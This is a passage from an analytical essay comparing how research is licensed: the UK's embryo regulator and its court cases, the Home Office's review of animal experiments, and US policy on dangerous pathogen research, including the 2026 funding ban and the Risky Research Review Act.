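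The HFEA survived, but it spent two and a half years under an official plan to close it. Discussions with the Department of Health had also reduced its membership from 19 to 12 (it now has 14), and the combined annual cost of the two regulators was due to fall by about 35%, from £14.4 million in 2010–11 to £9.3 million in 2014–15. A government can control a licensing body's size and budget even if it cannot tell the body how to decide a case. Nothing suggests that ministers used that power to influence a licence, but members and staff would have known they had it.

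### What judges will and won't decide

Campaigners who oppose a licence have to challenge it in court. English courts have been generous about who may bring such a case, which partly offsets the advantage that refused applicants usually have in judicial review.

The first major case concerned cloning. Bruno Quintavalle, a campaigner for the Pro-Life Alliance, argued that an embryo made by transferring a nucleus into an egg fell outside the 1990 Act, because the Act defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation. His argument, if accepted, would have left cloned embryos unregulated until Parliament passed a new law. Quintavalle won in the High Court but lost in the Court of Appeal and, in March 2003, in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. In *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle*, Lord Steyn said that judges should generally treat an Act as "always speaking"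 and apply it to current conditions. The HFEA kept its power to license work on cloned embryos.

Josephine Quintavalle, the director of CORE, brought the next case after the HFEA allowed Raj and Shahana Hashmi to select an embryo whose tissue would match their son's. He had a serious blood disorder, and blood from the new baby's umbilical cord could treat him. The Act let the HFEA license tests of whether an embryo was "suitable" to place in a woman, and CORE argued that "suitable" meant only that the embryo could become a healthy child. The High Court agreed, but the Court of Appeal and then, in 2005, the House of Lords ruled for the HFEA.

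The Lords treated the Hashmi case as a narrow question about the HFEA's powers and did not rule on the ethics, according to *What the House of Lords Hashmi ruling really means* in BioNews. *Law lords give the go ahead for creation of "saviour siblings"*, in the BMJ, reported that they read those powers so broadly that the HFEA could even have licensed the selection of embryos on social grounds, though it was unlikely to. The HFEA's permission stood, but the litigation had interrupted the Hashmis' attempts to have a matching child, which shows that even a failed challenge can delay a licensed activity.

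Judges are even less willing to second-guess the HFEA on science. In 2002 a patient wanted doctors to implant more than three eggs, which the HFEA had refused to allow. The Court of Appeal held in *Regina (Assisted Reproduction and Gynaecology Centre) v The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority* that judicial review was not the right way to challenge a scientific view, and that the HFEA's decision was not irrational just because scientists might disagree with it.

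The HFEA can lose in court when it mishandles evidence. In 2016 the Court of Appeal ruled for a couple who wanted to send their late daughter's eggs to an American clinic. When the HFEA refused permission, it materially misstated the evidence about what the daughter wanted, according to New Law Journal's *Medicine* (2016). This was a treatment case, but a research applicant could presumably use the same argument against a committee that misdescribed an application.

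### The Taranissi raids

The HFEA's most expensive legal defeat was against Mohamed Taranissi, a fertility doctor and clinic owner. On 15 January 2007 HFEA teams, with police, searched two London clinics he ran, to investigate claims that they had treated patients without a valid licence. That evening the BBC broadcast an undercover programme about the same clinics. The HFEA said the timing was a coincidence, which many people found hard to believe.

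Taranissi went to the High Court, and the HFEA conceded that it had given magistrates too little evidence to justify the search warrants. The court ruled the raids unlawful but rejected a claim that the HFEA had acted for an improper purpose. The HFEA agreed to pay most of Taranissi's costs. BioNews' *Raids on IVF clinics ruled unlawful* estimated these at £1.2 million, more than a tenth of the HFEA's annual spending. Dyer's (2007) *Fertility society calls for investigation into UK regulator's action* reported that the British Fertility Society then asked the Department of Health to investigate the affair. The HFEA also settled a libel claim and publicly accepted that Taranissi was committed to getting the best outcome for patients, according to 5RB's *IVF doctor settles HFEA libel claim*.

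The ruling was about search warrants and did not decide whether Taranissi should have a licence. It probably made the HFEA less willing to enter another legal dispute. A successful clinic can afford lawyers that a small regulator can't, and the same £1.2 million would be about 18% of the HFEA's operating income in 2025–26, even without adjusting for inflation. But the HFEA was largely to blame, because it had asked for the warrants on evidence it could not defend.

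One of Taranissi's clinics was back in court in 2013. In *Regina (Assisted Reproduction and Gynaecology Centre and another) v HFEA*, the High Court held that the HFEA could not make a new licence condition take effect until the clinic had used up its rights of appeal. The ruling protects licence holders from hasty decisions by the regulator, but it also lets them delay a new condition by appealing.

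### Clinic money and clinic members

The HFEA depends heavily on fees from fertility clinics. In November 2024 its chief executive, Peter Thompson, told members that 95% of income came from billable activities, according to minutes in the HFEA's *Authority meeting* (2025). The share for 2025–26 was nearer 85%. Timing may explain part of the difference, because the HFEA had fallen behind on replacing a computer system and planned to return some of its government grant and request it again the next year.

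Clinics can't threaten to withhold their fees, because it is illegal for them to operate without a licence and they have no rival regulator to switch to. A subtler problem is that the HFEA charges for each treatment, so it earns more when clinics treat more patients. McCracken found that some payers thought the charges too high or too unpredictable, and recommended a permanent group in which they could discuss fees with the HFEA. Such a group makes the HFEA more accountable to the clinics that fund it, which it also inspects.

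The membership raises a more obvious concern. At the November 2024 meeting, 4 of the 14 members declared interests in the fertility business:

- Tim Child worked as a clinician at an IVF company and was a consultant to a fertility company.
- Geeta Nargund was a clinician at a licensed clinic and held a licence.
- Anya Sizer was a fertility consultant and a trustee of the Fertility Alliance.
- Stephen Troup did consultancy work in the sector.

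Child also chaired the committee that advises on scientific advances, and Nargund was deputy chair of the one that approves genetic tests on embryos. But the members as a whole did not vote like a captured board that day. They agreed to ask the government for power to fine clinics, for formal written warnings, and for lower thresholds for suspending a licence or adding conditions to it. They also decided not to look into regulating clinics' prices before 2028, saying the HFEA lacked the resources. Clinics would have welcomed the delay, though the reason is believable for a body with fewer than 90 staff.

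None of the four declarations mentioned embryo research. Research applicants pay the HFEA almost nothing, and a clinic would make little money from somebody else's basic science. Researchers and clinics do overlap, since researchers get most of their embryos from clinic patients who have finished treatment. Even so, if the HFEA is too friendly to embryo research, it is more likely because its members and staff share the researchers' view that the work is worthwhile, and rules on conflicts of interest do very little about that.

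### The 28-day recommendation

Opponents of embryo research have complained about this friendliness for years. During the Hashmi litigation Quintavalle, the CORE director, described the HFEA as "an unelected organisation representing the interests of the infertility networks" and said Parliament should be the main decision-maker. The HFEA has taken sides on what the law should permit. In November 2005, a year before the hybrid applications arrived, it told the government that researchers should be allowed to make hybrid embryos.

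In 2023 the HFEA published proposals for reforming the Act. Many would make the regulation of clinics tougher, including by adding a power to fine. The most controversial question was the 14-day limit on growing embryos, which the members discussed at their November 2024 meeting.

The scientific argument for a longer limit is that researchers know very little about how an embryo develops between 14 and 28 days, when some miscarriages happen and some congenital conditions begin. After 28 days they can study tissue from miscarriages and terminations, which helps explain why the proposed limit stops there. Staff also told the members that the Health Council of the Netherlands, an advisory body, had recommended 28 days in 2023. The members agreed "with a clear majority" that there was a case for changing the law, and settled on 28 days as the new upper limit. The minutes don't include a vote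 count.

A team would have to justify going past day 14 and ask for the shortest extension its research required, so not every project could use the full 28 days. BioNews reported that the law would also have to drop or change its reference to the primitive streak.

The HFEA's own proposal would change its job more than one might expect from the number of days. It now has no say over the 14-day limit, so nobody gains by lobbying it for an extra week. Under the proposal, it would have to decide for each project whether a team needs 17 days or 25. A critic can fairly say that the HFEA has asked for more discretion in an area where it already favours applicants. A critic could also say that the limit does little to restrain research if it is extended once scientists can reach it.

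The HFEA's best reply is that it can't change the limit itself. It has made a public recommendation, which Parliament can reject. Its chair told members that an expert regulator is expected to advise the government on the law. The House of Lords gave a similar answer in the Hashmi case, holding that Parliament had set up the HFEA to make informed judgments as technology developed. The HFEA has annoyed researchers as well as their opponents, as the hybrid delay and McCracken's findings show. It would not have kept two teams waiting for 14 months if it simply did what scientists wanted, though that doesn't prove its decisions are right.

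Neither reply quite deals with the worry about prejudgment. A body that has campaigned for a kind of research has some reason to want the first projects to go ahead, and it would then decide whether to license them. Parliament could reduce the problem by giving someone else the job of advising on the law.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent ethics body, already does that job to some extent. It has been reviewing the 14-day rule and held a citizens' summit with more than 100 people broadly representative of the population. It says it aims to give the government evidence on the options without arguing for any one of them. In June 2026 it planned to publish its final report that autumn. It was already urging the government to update the Act, and it wanted separate rules for embryos and embryo models because treating the two alike had effectively halted research on models in Australia.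 At that point the 14-day rule was still law, and the HFEA still had no power to fine a clinic.

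## Animal experiments licensed inside the Home Office

The HFEA decides on at most three new research projects a year, while the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, licensed 472 new animal research projects in 2024. Home Office inspectors also face harder moral decisions, because Parliament settled in advance how much protection an embryo deserves but told officials to weigh animals' suffering against the benefits in each case.

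### Three licences and two tests

The Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 covers work on living vertebrates, and on octopuses and their relatives, that may cause pain, suffering, distress or lasting harm. An experiment normally needs three licences. A personal licence lets someone carry out certain procedures on certain species, an establishment licence covers the place, and a project licence authorises a programme of work for up to five years. The Home Office unit that runs the system reported 13,311 personal licences, 134 establishment licences and 2,315 project licences in force at the end of 2024 (*Animals in Science Regulation Unit annual report 2024*). Separating the licences makes project decisions easier, because an inspector reading a proposal can largely assume that the staff are skilled and the cages are adequate.

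A project has to pass two tests. The first, known as the 3Rs, requires researchers to use a non-animal method if a satisfactory one exists (replacement), use as few animals as the science allows (reduction), and cause as little suffering as possible (refinement).

The second test is harm-benefit analysis. Under the official advice note *The Harm–Benefit Analysis Process* (2015), inspectors estimate the likely harms to the animals and the likely benefits of the work, and decide whether the benefits justify the harms. Harms and benefits have no common unit. If a project would give 500 mice tumours for a small chance of a better cancer drug, an inspector has to decide how much a mouse's suffering counts, and two conscientious inspectors could disagree.

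Each set of procedures in a project also gets a severity category, which limits how much the animals may suffer. The categories are mild, moderate, severe and non-recovery. In non-recovery procedures, the animal is under anaesthetic throughout and never wakes. "Moderate" covers short-term moderate pain and long-lasting mild pain. *Animal research statistics for Great Britain, 2025* (Hobson, 2026) reports that researchers carried out about 2.54 million procedures in 2025, and that 81% of them were mild or below the threshold for mild.

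### Who decides

The Animal Welfare and Ethical Review Body at the researcher's own institution reviews an application first, with advice from the institution's vet and animal care staff. In this delegated review, the applicant's institution does part of the regulator's checking. An ASRU inspector, trained as a vet or doctor, then formally assesses the application and recommends granting or refusing the licence. The decision is legally the home secretary's, and ASRU issues the licence in their name. The HFEA, by contrast, is a separate legal body that makes its own decisions.

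People outside the Home Office see very few applications. The Animals in Science Committee, an independent body that advises the government, has traditionally reviewed applications involving wild-caught primates, endangered species, or severe procedures on primates, cats, dogs or horses, along with anything novel or contentious. Its members questioned the applicant in person and recommended whether to grant the licence and on what conditions, but the Home Office could ignore the recommendation.

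In December 2025, the committee asked to give up most of this work. Its chair argued in *Proposal for a thematic approach* (Robinson, 2025) that advice on one licence helped only that licence and took too much of the members' time. The committee would instead review groups of similar licences, and might look at primate neuroscience once every five years. The minister accepted this as the default in May 2026 in *Letter from Lord Hanson Response to the ASC proposal* (Hanson, 2026), though the committee can still review a single application that is novel or contentious.

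The change has a good precedent. The committee had already reviewed licences for the forced swim test, in which researchers put a rodent in water and time how long it struggles. The government then required better scientific justification and less harmful methods in every current and future licence that used the test. But Robinson listed "perception of reduced scrutiny" as a risk, and scrutiny is in fact reduced. Licences last up to five years and reviews happen every five years, so a severe primate project could finish before any outsider looked at a project of its kind.

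### Time and inspectors

ASRU aims to review a new application within 40 working days, or 55 if it is complex, and the same limit applies to each revised version. Applications in 2024 went through an average of 2.4 versions before approval, according to *Animal Experiments*, a minister's written answer to an MP (Jarvis, 2024). At 40 days per version, the average application would spend up to 96 working days, or about 19 weeks, with the regulator, plus the time the applicant spends rewriting. ASRU's annual report gives only the targets, so the actual times may be shorter or longer.

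The number of inspectors fell from 25 at the end of 2020 to 13 at the end of 2024. By ASRU's own figures, the number of licences granted per inspector jumped from 21.9 in 2021 to 57.7 in 2024, but this exaggerates the change. The later figure seems to count only the inspectors who work on licensing, whom ASRU separated from those who enforce the rules in 2021. Dividing by all inspectors gives a fairer comparison:

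| Year | Project licences granted | Average number of inspectors | Licences per inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 626 | 18 | 35 |
| 2016 | 533 | 15 | 36 |
| 2021 | 497 | 23 | 22 |
| 2024 | 472 | 14 | 33 |

By this measure the load in 2024 was half as high again as in 2021, but slightly below that of 2012.

Inspectors still have little time for each case. At 2.4 versions each, the 472 new licences required about 1,130 readings, and ASRU also approved 905 amendments to existing licences. If each amendment took one reading, the 8.2 full-time-equivalent licensing inspectors each had about 250 documents to assess in the year, more than one per working day. Many amendments are presumably minor. But some licences run to several hundred pages, according to NC3Rs' *Rethinking the project licence application and assessment process to maximise 3Rs impacts* (2026), a review the Home Office commissioned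 from the national centre for reducing and replacing animal use.

### Is it a rubber stamp?

Between the start of 2018 and April 2026, the Home Office refused one application for a project licence. It granted 3,460 licences from 2018 to 2024 alone. *Animal Experiments* (Jarvis, 2025) reports that the Home Office refused the application, for a training and education project, in November 2024 because a satisfactory alternative to animals existed.

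Critics take the rarity of refusals as proof of a rubber stamp. Ministers have given much the same reply for 35 years. Rumbold (1991), then a Home Office minister, told MPs that inspectors discussed most project applications with researchers at an early stage, that researchers redrafted many of them, and that applicants normally withdrew those that were too weak. The Home Office gave the same explanation for refusing nobody from 2004 to 2006. In June 2026, Hanson (2026) repeated in *Animal Experiments* that the number of refusals does not indicate how robust the system is.

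That is right, since a skilled reviewer and a random one can have the same approval rate. The average of 2.4 versions also shows that inspectors send applications back, but it doesn't show what changed between versions. One applicant might have halved the number of mice, while another reworded a paragraph. NC3Rs found that the form spreads related information over several sections and makes applicants enter much of it twice, so the form probably causes some of the rewriting.

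There is less evidence that applicants drop bad projects. Jarvis said in 2024 that the regulator did not count withdrawals but reported that they were rare. Revision can fix a badly designed experiment but can't do much for one whose purpose doesn't justify the suffering. A project like that should be refused or withdrawn, but the Home Office has almost no refusals or withdrawals. The only refusal since 2018 was on replacement grounds, so in those eight years no project has been formally refused because its harms outweighed its benefits.

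Such projects may never reach the Home Office. An applicant must first have funding and pass local review, and a funder is unlikely to pay for a cruel experiment with no clear use. Or inspectors may nearly always find the benefits large enough. Azilagbetor, Shaw and Elger (2024), in *Animal Research Regulation*, consider legitimate reasons for high approval rates and ways review could let unacceptable studies through. They propose a public platform to show how regulators screen out unethical experiments. For Britain, the platform would be most useful if it reported how many projects stopped at each stage, and compared first and final versions to show how many animals or severe procedures the inspectors had removed.

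### Evidence on the quality of decisions

The British Union for the Abolition of Vivisection, a campaign group now called Cruelty Free International, challenged the Home Office's use of severity ratings in court. It had sent an undercover investigator into a Cambridge University laboratory where researchers damaged the brains of marmosets to study human brain disease. The group argued that the Home Office had wrongly rated the experiments "moderate" instead of "substantial", then the highest category for animals that regained consciousness. A High Court judge agreed in 2007, but the Court of Appeal reversed the decision on that point in 2008.

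The best direct evidence on the quality of the paperwork is the Animals in Science Committee's *Report of the Licence Analysis Subgroup*, completed in 2020. The subgroup read 11 licences, seven for rodents and four for primates, chosen at random within each category from those ASRU had granted in 2017 and 2018 without referring them to the committee. It found "significant variability in quality". Some licences did not make clear what scientific question the work would answer, what new knowledge it would produce, or how the applicant had chosen the number of animals. Eleven licences are too few to estimate how common these faults were, and the subgroup assessed the documents, not the experiments. Still, ASRU had approved licences with these faults, and an inspector can hardly weigh a project's benefits if the application doesn't state them.

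The subgroup thought the severity ratings were generally correct but the rules behind them were vague. Under the guidance, a protocol counts as severe if "any" animals are expected to suffer severely, but nobody had defined how likely the suffering had to be. Suppose each of 100 mice has a 2% chance of suffering severely. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. An inspector could rate the protocol severe because severe suffering is likely somewhere in the group, or give it a lower rating because it is unlikely for any one mouse.

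There is a larger gap in safety testing. A contract laboratory can get one project licence to test many substances for its customers before anyone knows which ones. Inspectors therefore can't consider whether a particular drug or pesticide is worth having. They weigh the harm to the animals only against the value of knowing whether a substance is toxic. One such laboratory had set up its own committee to consider the benefits of each substance, but that meant the laboratory made the decision instead of the regulator.

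The Home Office took almost five years to answer. In March 2025 the Animals in Science Regulation Policy Unit (2025), which advises ministers separately from ASRU, apologised for the delay. It broadly agreed that somebody should oversee the choice of substances, and pointed out that the form already included a question about how laboratories decide which work to accept. It left several other points to the NC3Rs review.

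That review came out in September 2026 and found some of the same faults. Applicants often wrote at length about the general benefits of their field without identifying the gap in knowledge they meant to fill. NC3Rs made 12 recommendations, including a single overview section with the information needed for harm-benefit analysis. It estimated that its changes would shorten a typical application by about a quarter. NC3Rs based the recommendations on an analysis of the form and interviews with 25 people in the sector, at least one from an animal welfare charity, but did not test whether inspectors reach the right decisions.

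### After the licence is granted

ASRU audited 68 establishments in 2024, about half of the total. A visit normally lasts one day, and only 10 of the audits were unannounced. ASRU also confirmed 146 breaches at 45 establishments. The establishments reported 101 of these themselves, ASRU found another 36 in the notices that researchers must send when an experiment exceeds its limits, and audits uncovered four. A one-day visit is unlikely to reveal that a mouse went without water last month, so enforcement depends almost entirely on laboratories reporting honestly.

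Penalties are light. In 110 of the 146 cases, the only consequence was advice from an inspector. One of these cases involved 3,817 mice, in a project that used more mice than its licence allowed. Cruelty Free International points to a breach reported for 2023 that involved 102,775 animals and ended in a letter of reprimand. Egan says in a parliamentary petition, *Launch a public inquiry into the regulation of animal experimentation*, that no breach has led to a fine or prosecution in ten years. The petition had 16,654 signatures in autumn 2026.

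The number of animals in a breach is a poor guide to the harm. The 2024 cases involved 22,204 animals, but 15,577 were in one building with a faulty boiler, where five animals suffered. In total, ASRU counted 189 animals that suffered more than brief, mild harm because of a breach, down from 553 in 2023. Heavier penalties might also lead laboratories to stop reporting their own breaches, which would deprive ASRU of most of its information.

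### What the caseload allows and what the ministry costs

A body that decides hundreds of cases a year can employ full-time specialists and learn from its own record. If one application in 20 deserved refusal, ASRU would receive about 24 such applications a year, far more than the HFEA would. With that many applications, ASRU could test how consistently its inspectors decide and compare the suffering applicants predicted with what they later reported. Repeated applications have already led to standard protocols for breeding genetically altered mice and fish, and NC3Rs wants a library of standard steps for other work.

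Being part of a ministry has some advantages. The figures on refusals are public largely because MPs can question the minister responsible. Ministers can also tighten policy without a new Act, as they did with the restrictions on the use of primates that took effect in August 2025 (ASRU, 2025). But the inspectors have no board or chair of their own to defend them if a minister wants a different answer or a smaller unit. Fee income was about £4.9 million in the year to March 2020 and £5.0 million in the year to March 2025. Inflation had reduced what the money could buy, but a collapse in income does not explain why the number of inspectors halved. The Home Office was reorganising the unit throughout those years and spent £716,508 on consultants in one of them.

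The other drawback is secrecy. The HFEA publishes the minutes of its licensing decisions, but the Home Office publishes only a short non-technical summary of each animal project and keeps the licence itself confidential. Applicants therefore can't learn from successful applications elsewhere, and critics can't check an inspector's reasoning. In 2023 Britain's information regulator allowed the Home Office to withhold details of project licences on grounds that included health and safety (ICO, 2023). The campaigners have since reported a victory on the wider issue, saying that the Upper Tribunal found secrecy around UK animal experiments unlawful (Gibson, 2026). A week later NC3Rs recommended that the Home Office publish the new overview section of every licence, which would let outsiders read the case for each project in the applicant's own words.

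## American review of dangerous pathogen research

The United States controls most dangerous pathogen research through conditions on federal grants, whereas Britain requires a licence for an animal experiment regardless of who funds it. People and laboratories that hold certain pathogens must register with the US government, and a few kinds of experiment need its approval. Otherwise, no federal law requires a licence for each project. Researchers who break the funding rules can lose their grants, but the rules mostly don't apply to researchers who have never taken federal money.

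### The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee

In 1974 a group of American biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms, until somebody had assessed the dangers. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee the same year. In 1976 the NIH issued safety guidelines that banned some experiments and sorted the rest by the precautions they needed. Universities' biosafety committees reviewed routine experiments, while the national committee debated new or disputed cases in public and advised the NIH director.

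The guidelines bound only institutions that took NIH money for this kind of work, though many companies followed them voluntarily. After years without a serious accident, NIH relaxed the rules, and by the early 1980s most experiments no longer needed the committee's attention. One advantage of funding rules is that they are easier to change than a statute. Britain's statutory 14-day limit on embryo research, by contrast, has stayed the same since 1990, partly because only Parliament can change it.

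The committee then turned to gene transfer, in which doctors put genetic material into a patient's cells to treat a disease. It reviewed the first approved gene therapy trial, which began in 1990. But by statute, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also had to clear each trial, and researchers complained about the two reviews. In 1996 the NIH director, Harold Varmus, proposed abolishing the committee. NIH kept it after protests, but in 1997 removed it from the approval process and left it to discuss novel trials in public.

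Two years later, in September 1999, an 18-year-old volunteer named Jesse Gelsinger died in a safety trial the committee had reviewed. He had a mild form of a rare liver disorder, which he controlled with diet and drugs, and he knew the trial would not cure him. Doctors at the University of Pennsylvania gave him a modified virus carrying the missing gene, and he died four days later. When the committee discussed the trial in 1995, reviewers had questioned whether it should enrol fairly healthy volunteers. The committee approved it after the researchers agreed to change how they would deliver the virus. The New York Times Magazine reported in 1999 that the FDA later had them return to the original method, and that nobody told the committee.

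NIH then asked other teams that used the same type of virus for their safety records. Its rules required them to report serious adverse events promptly, but they had done so for only 39 of 691. The lead researcher in Gelsinger's trial also held a stake in a company that stood to profit from the work. The committee had raised a sensible question before the trial began, but it had no reliable way to learn what happened afterwards.

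In 2013 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the American government on health, recommended that the committee review only exceptional trials, because the FDA and local committees already covered the rest. NIH ended case review in 2019. The committee was renamed and now advises on emerging technologies in general. Britain's Animals in Science Committee similarly moved from single cases to themes in 2026.

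NIH may replace the guidelines too. Its *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, proposes a policy covering all biological hazards in their place. The agency wants to strengthen the role of universities' own biosafety committees and cut red tape for low-risk work, which would make oversight rely more on delegated review.

### The 2017 framework

Pathogen research became controversial again in 2011, when two teams with NIH funding made a bird flu virus more transmissible between mammals. Supporters said such "gain-of-function" work could provide early warning of the next pandemic, while critics said it could start one. In 2014 the government stopped funding gain-of-function research on influenza and two coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, and in 2017 it replaced the pause with a review system.

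The 2017 framework covered "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". A potential pandemic pathogen is one that is likely to spread widely among people and make many of them seriously ill, and an enhanced one is a pathogen that somebody has made more transmissible or more harmful. The process had four steps:

1. An NIH institute, usually the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, found a proposal that it wanted to fund and that it could "reasonably anticipate" would create, transfer or use such a pathogen.
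2. The institute referred the proposal to the Department of Health and Human Services, of which NIH is part.
3. A committee of federal officials from several fields weighed the risks and benefits and made a recommendation.
4. The institute decided whether to fund the project, and on what conditions.

By early 2023 the committee had reviewed three projects. The public learned of the first two, both on influenza, from a news report in 2019, after the committee had cleared them. The department did not publish the reviews or name the reviewers. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Tom Inglesby protested that the government was funding dangerous experiments without telling the public why it thought they were safe enough.

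Three cases in about five years might mean that very few projects were dangerous, or that the institutes referred too few of them. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found in January 2023 that the department had never defined "reasonably anticipated", so institutes could apply the test differently. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a government panel of outside experts, concluded the same year that the definition of an enhanced pathogen was too narrow. The American Society for Microbiology (2023) supported the board's work on revising the rules.

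The best-known project that NIH did not refer was a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York research group, which passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology for work on bat coronaviruses. NIH decided that the work fell outside the 2017 framework, but saw enough risk to require EcoHealth to stop and report if certain results appeared. In January 2023 the health department's inspector general found that NIH had not monitored the grant effectively. EcoHealth had submitted a progress report nearly two years late, and NIH was slow to follow it up. The inspector general did not rule on whether NIH should have referred the project. NIH has said that the viruses studied under the grant were too distantly related to the virus that causes Covid-19 to have become it.

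### A funder that reviews its own grants

Under the 2017 framework, the institute that referred a project for review had already judged it to be good science and wanted to fund it. A referral would delay the project, create extra work and perhaps attract bad publicity. The institute also made the final decision after the committee had advised it. Britain's embryo authority may be too sympathetic to researchers, but it has no grant programme of its own.

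A conflict of interest at the referral stage can make even an excellent review committee ineffective. Suppose a funder receives ten proposals that are too dangerous to approve and refers only three to the committee. If the committee stops 95% of the dangerous projects it sees, it stops 3 × 0.95 = 2.85 on average, and about seven of the ten go ahead.

There are reasons to leave some of the work with the funder. Its staff read every proposal and understand the science, and they can stop a project by withholding the next payment. They also have reason to be careful, since they will get much of the blame for an accident. But the funder can do this work without making the final decision or being the only one who checks which projects need review.

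### The 2024 policy and the 2025 order

The Biden administration published a broader policy in May 2024, when concerns about the origins of Covid still lingered, according to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024). The policy divided risky research into two categories. Category 1 was "dual use" research, whose results somebody could misuse to do serious harm. The researcher's institution and the funder would oversee it. Category 2 was research expected to produce or use a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential. It also needed a department-level review, though the funder still made the final decision.

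The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, directing agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran, and to suspend it elsewhere until a new policy was ready. The replacement was due within 120 days, but the White House approved it on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

The suspension took effect much sooner. NIH issued notices carrying out the order in May and June 2025. In July the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) and 39 other organisations wrote to the NIH director with concerns about how agencies were implementing it, according to AAMC's *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research and Royalty Transparency Bills*. A president can evidently stop a whole field of publicly funded research in a day, without a hearing for any individual project. The HFEA,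 by contrast, must apply the tests in the Act to each application, even when ministers dislike the research.

### The 2026 ban

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) called this the first explicit prohibition of its kind. The ban covers work that could have serious consequences for society and that seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible. The policy also bans funding for life sciences research in "countries of concern", and for research abroad by institutions or individuals of concern.

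A project that "could potentially" lead to one of the seven outcomes can still get federal money after a review. The lead researcher first decides whether the project falls under either definition and attests to this in writing. If the project might fall under one, a committee of at least five experts at the researcher's institution helps assess the risks and benefits and write a plan for avoiding the banned outcomes. The funder checks the attestation and sends the project to a single national review body of officials and experts. This body makes a recommendation, within 90 days if practicable, and the funder decides.

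The policy corrects some of the faults of the 2017 framework. The review body has to provide its members' names, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and publish an annual report on its recommendations. It may also audit up to 25% of the attestations in which researchers said their work was not covered. That addresses the referral problem, though a false attestation has at most a one in four chance of being audited in a given year.

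The basic conflict remains, because the funding agencies set up the review body and can reject its advice, even though the policy calls the body "independent". The Executive Office of the President also makes the final decisions on how every agency carries out the policy.

The definitions are the policy's weakest part. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier rules relied on lists of particular pathogens, while the new ones depend on what the research might cause. The change makes sense because nobody can list a pathogen that does not exist yet. But a "biological agent" now includes any microorganism that can harm a person, an animal or a plant, and the policy does not put a number on "substantial risk". A project has the "potential" for one of the outcomes only if experts see a "non-trivial likelihood" of it. Two reviewers could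 agree that a project has a 5% chance of making a virus more transmissible and still disagree about whether the policy bans the project or merely requires a review.

According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some supporters of tighter regulation fear that the vague wording will make the rules more confusing. ASM (2026) objects that the policy's broad categories include research the country needs to deal with outbreaks. The administration answers that the policy does not prohibit the development of essential medical products and countermeasures. The policy also lets reviewers count a project's contribution to such products as a benefit, but a cautious university may not want to rely on that when it could lose five years of federal funding.

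A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences money for up to five years. This would be ruinous for most universities but wouldn't affect a company that has never had a federal grant. Institutions that receive this money must also check their privately funded research and report any that meets the definitions. Institutions that don't receive it are only "strongly encouraged" to do the same. The administration acknowledged in a footnote that stopping all such research would take a new statute. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that a working group will explore rules for privately funded work.

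The policy set deadlines of 18 October 2026 for the review body, 17 November for agencies' guidance to institutions, and 16 January 2027 for the institutions' own committees. The 2025 suspension continues until agencies have issued their guidance and the review system exists. On that timetable, a researcher with an acceptable project could wait 20 months before anyone considers it. By comparison, the HFEA's two hybrid embryo teams waited 14 months.

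### The Risky Research Review Act

Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, wants Congress to take the decision away from the funders. He introduced a bill in 2024, revised it with Democratic senator Gary Peters, and reintroduced it in March 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025) would create the Life Sciences Research Security Board, an independent agency within the executive branch.

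Under section 7901, the board would mainly review gain-of-function research and dual use research on "high-consequence pathogens". The bill defines gain-of-function research as an experiment that may make such a pathogen more transmissible or virulent. It lists many of these pathogens, including Ebola, Nipah and most influenza A viruses other than seasonal flu. The board could add pathogens and types of research by majority vote.

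Section 7902 covers membership. The president would appoint nine people for up to two four-year terms:

- an executive director, who must be a distinguished life scientist
- five other life scientists from outside government
- two national security experts from outside government
- one biosafety expert from outside government

No member could have been a federal employee in the previous three years. At most four could be current or former employees or subcontractors of five named bodies, including the Defense Department and the infectious disease institute at NIH. The president could dismiss members only for causes such as neglect of duty. Whether this protection holds depends on how far Congress may limit the president's power over officials.

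A board member who has taken part in high-risk research would have to disclose it. The Office of Government Ethics would examine this as a potential conflict of interest, and the board could exclude the member from a case or remove the member altogether. Under a stricter rule, nobody could serve as executive director within three years of taking part in federally funded high-risk research. Section 7903 would let the board hire up to 25 other staff. Each agency would lend the board at least one employee for technical help, but agency employees could not influence a decision on research their own agency funds.

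Sections 7904 and 7905 make the board's decisions binding. An agency could not fund high-risk research without the board's approval. Applicants would have to state, under penalty of perjury, whether their research is high-risk, and the agency would have to certify the answer either way. The agency would also have to notify the board at least 30 days before making any life sciences award, whether or not the research is high-risk. If a project became riskier than expected, the researchers would have to pause it within 24 hours.

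Section 7906 gives the board 120 days to decide by majority vote and to set minimum safety and security requirements. The board would consider 11 factors, including threats to public health, the expected benefits, and whether a less risky method could produce the same benefits. No single factor is decisive. The bill gives refused researchers no right of appeal, though the head of the funding agency can ask for a meeting. The remaining sections require periodic audits and authorise $30 million a year for the board.

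| | 2026 policy | Risky Research Review Act |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Executive policy | Statute |
| Effect of the review | Recommendation to the funder | Binding on the funder |
| Normal time limit | 90 days, if practicable | 120 days |
| Urgent cases | Review within 30 days | Temporary funding if the board is silent for 15 days |
| Outright ban | Dangerous gain-of-function research and work with entities of concern | None |
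| Laboratories with no federal money | Encouraged to follow it | Not covered |

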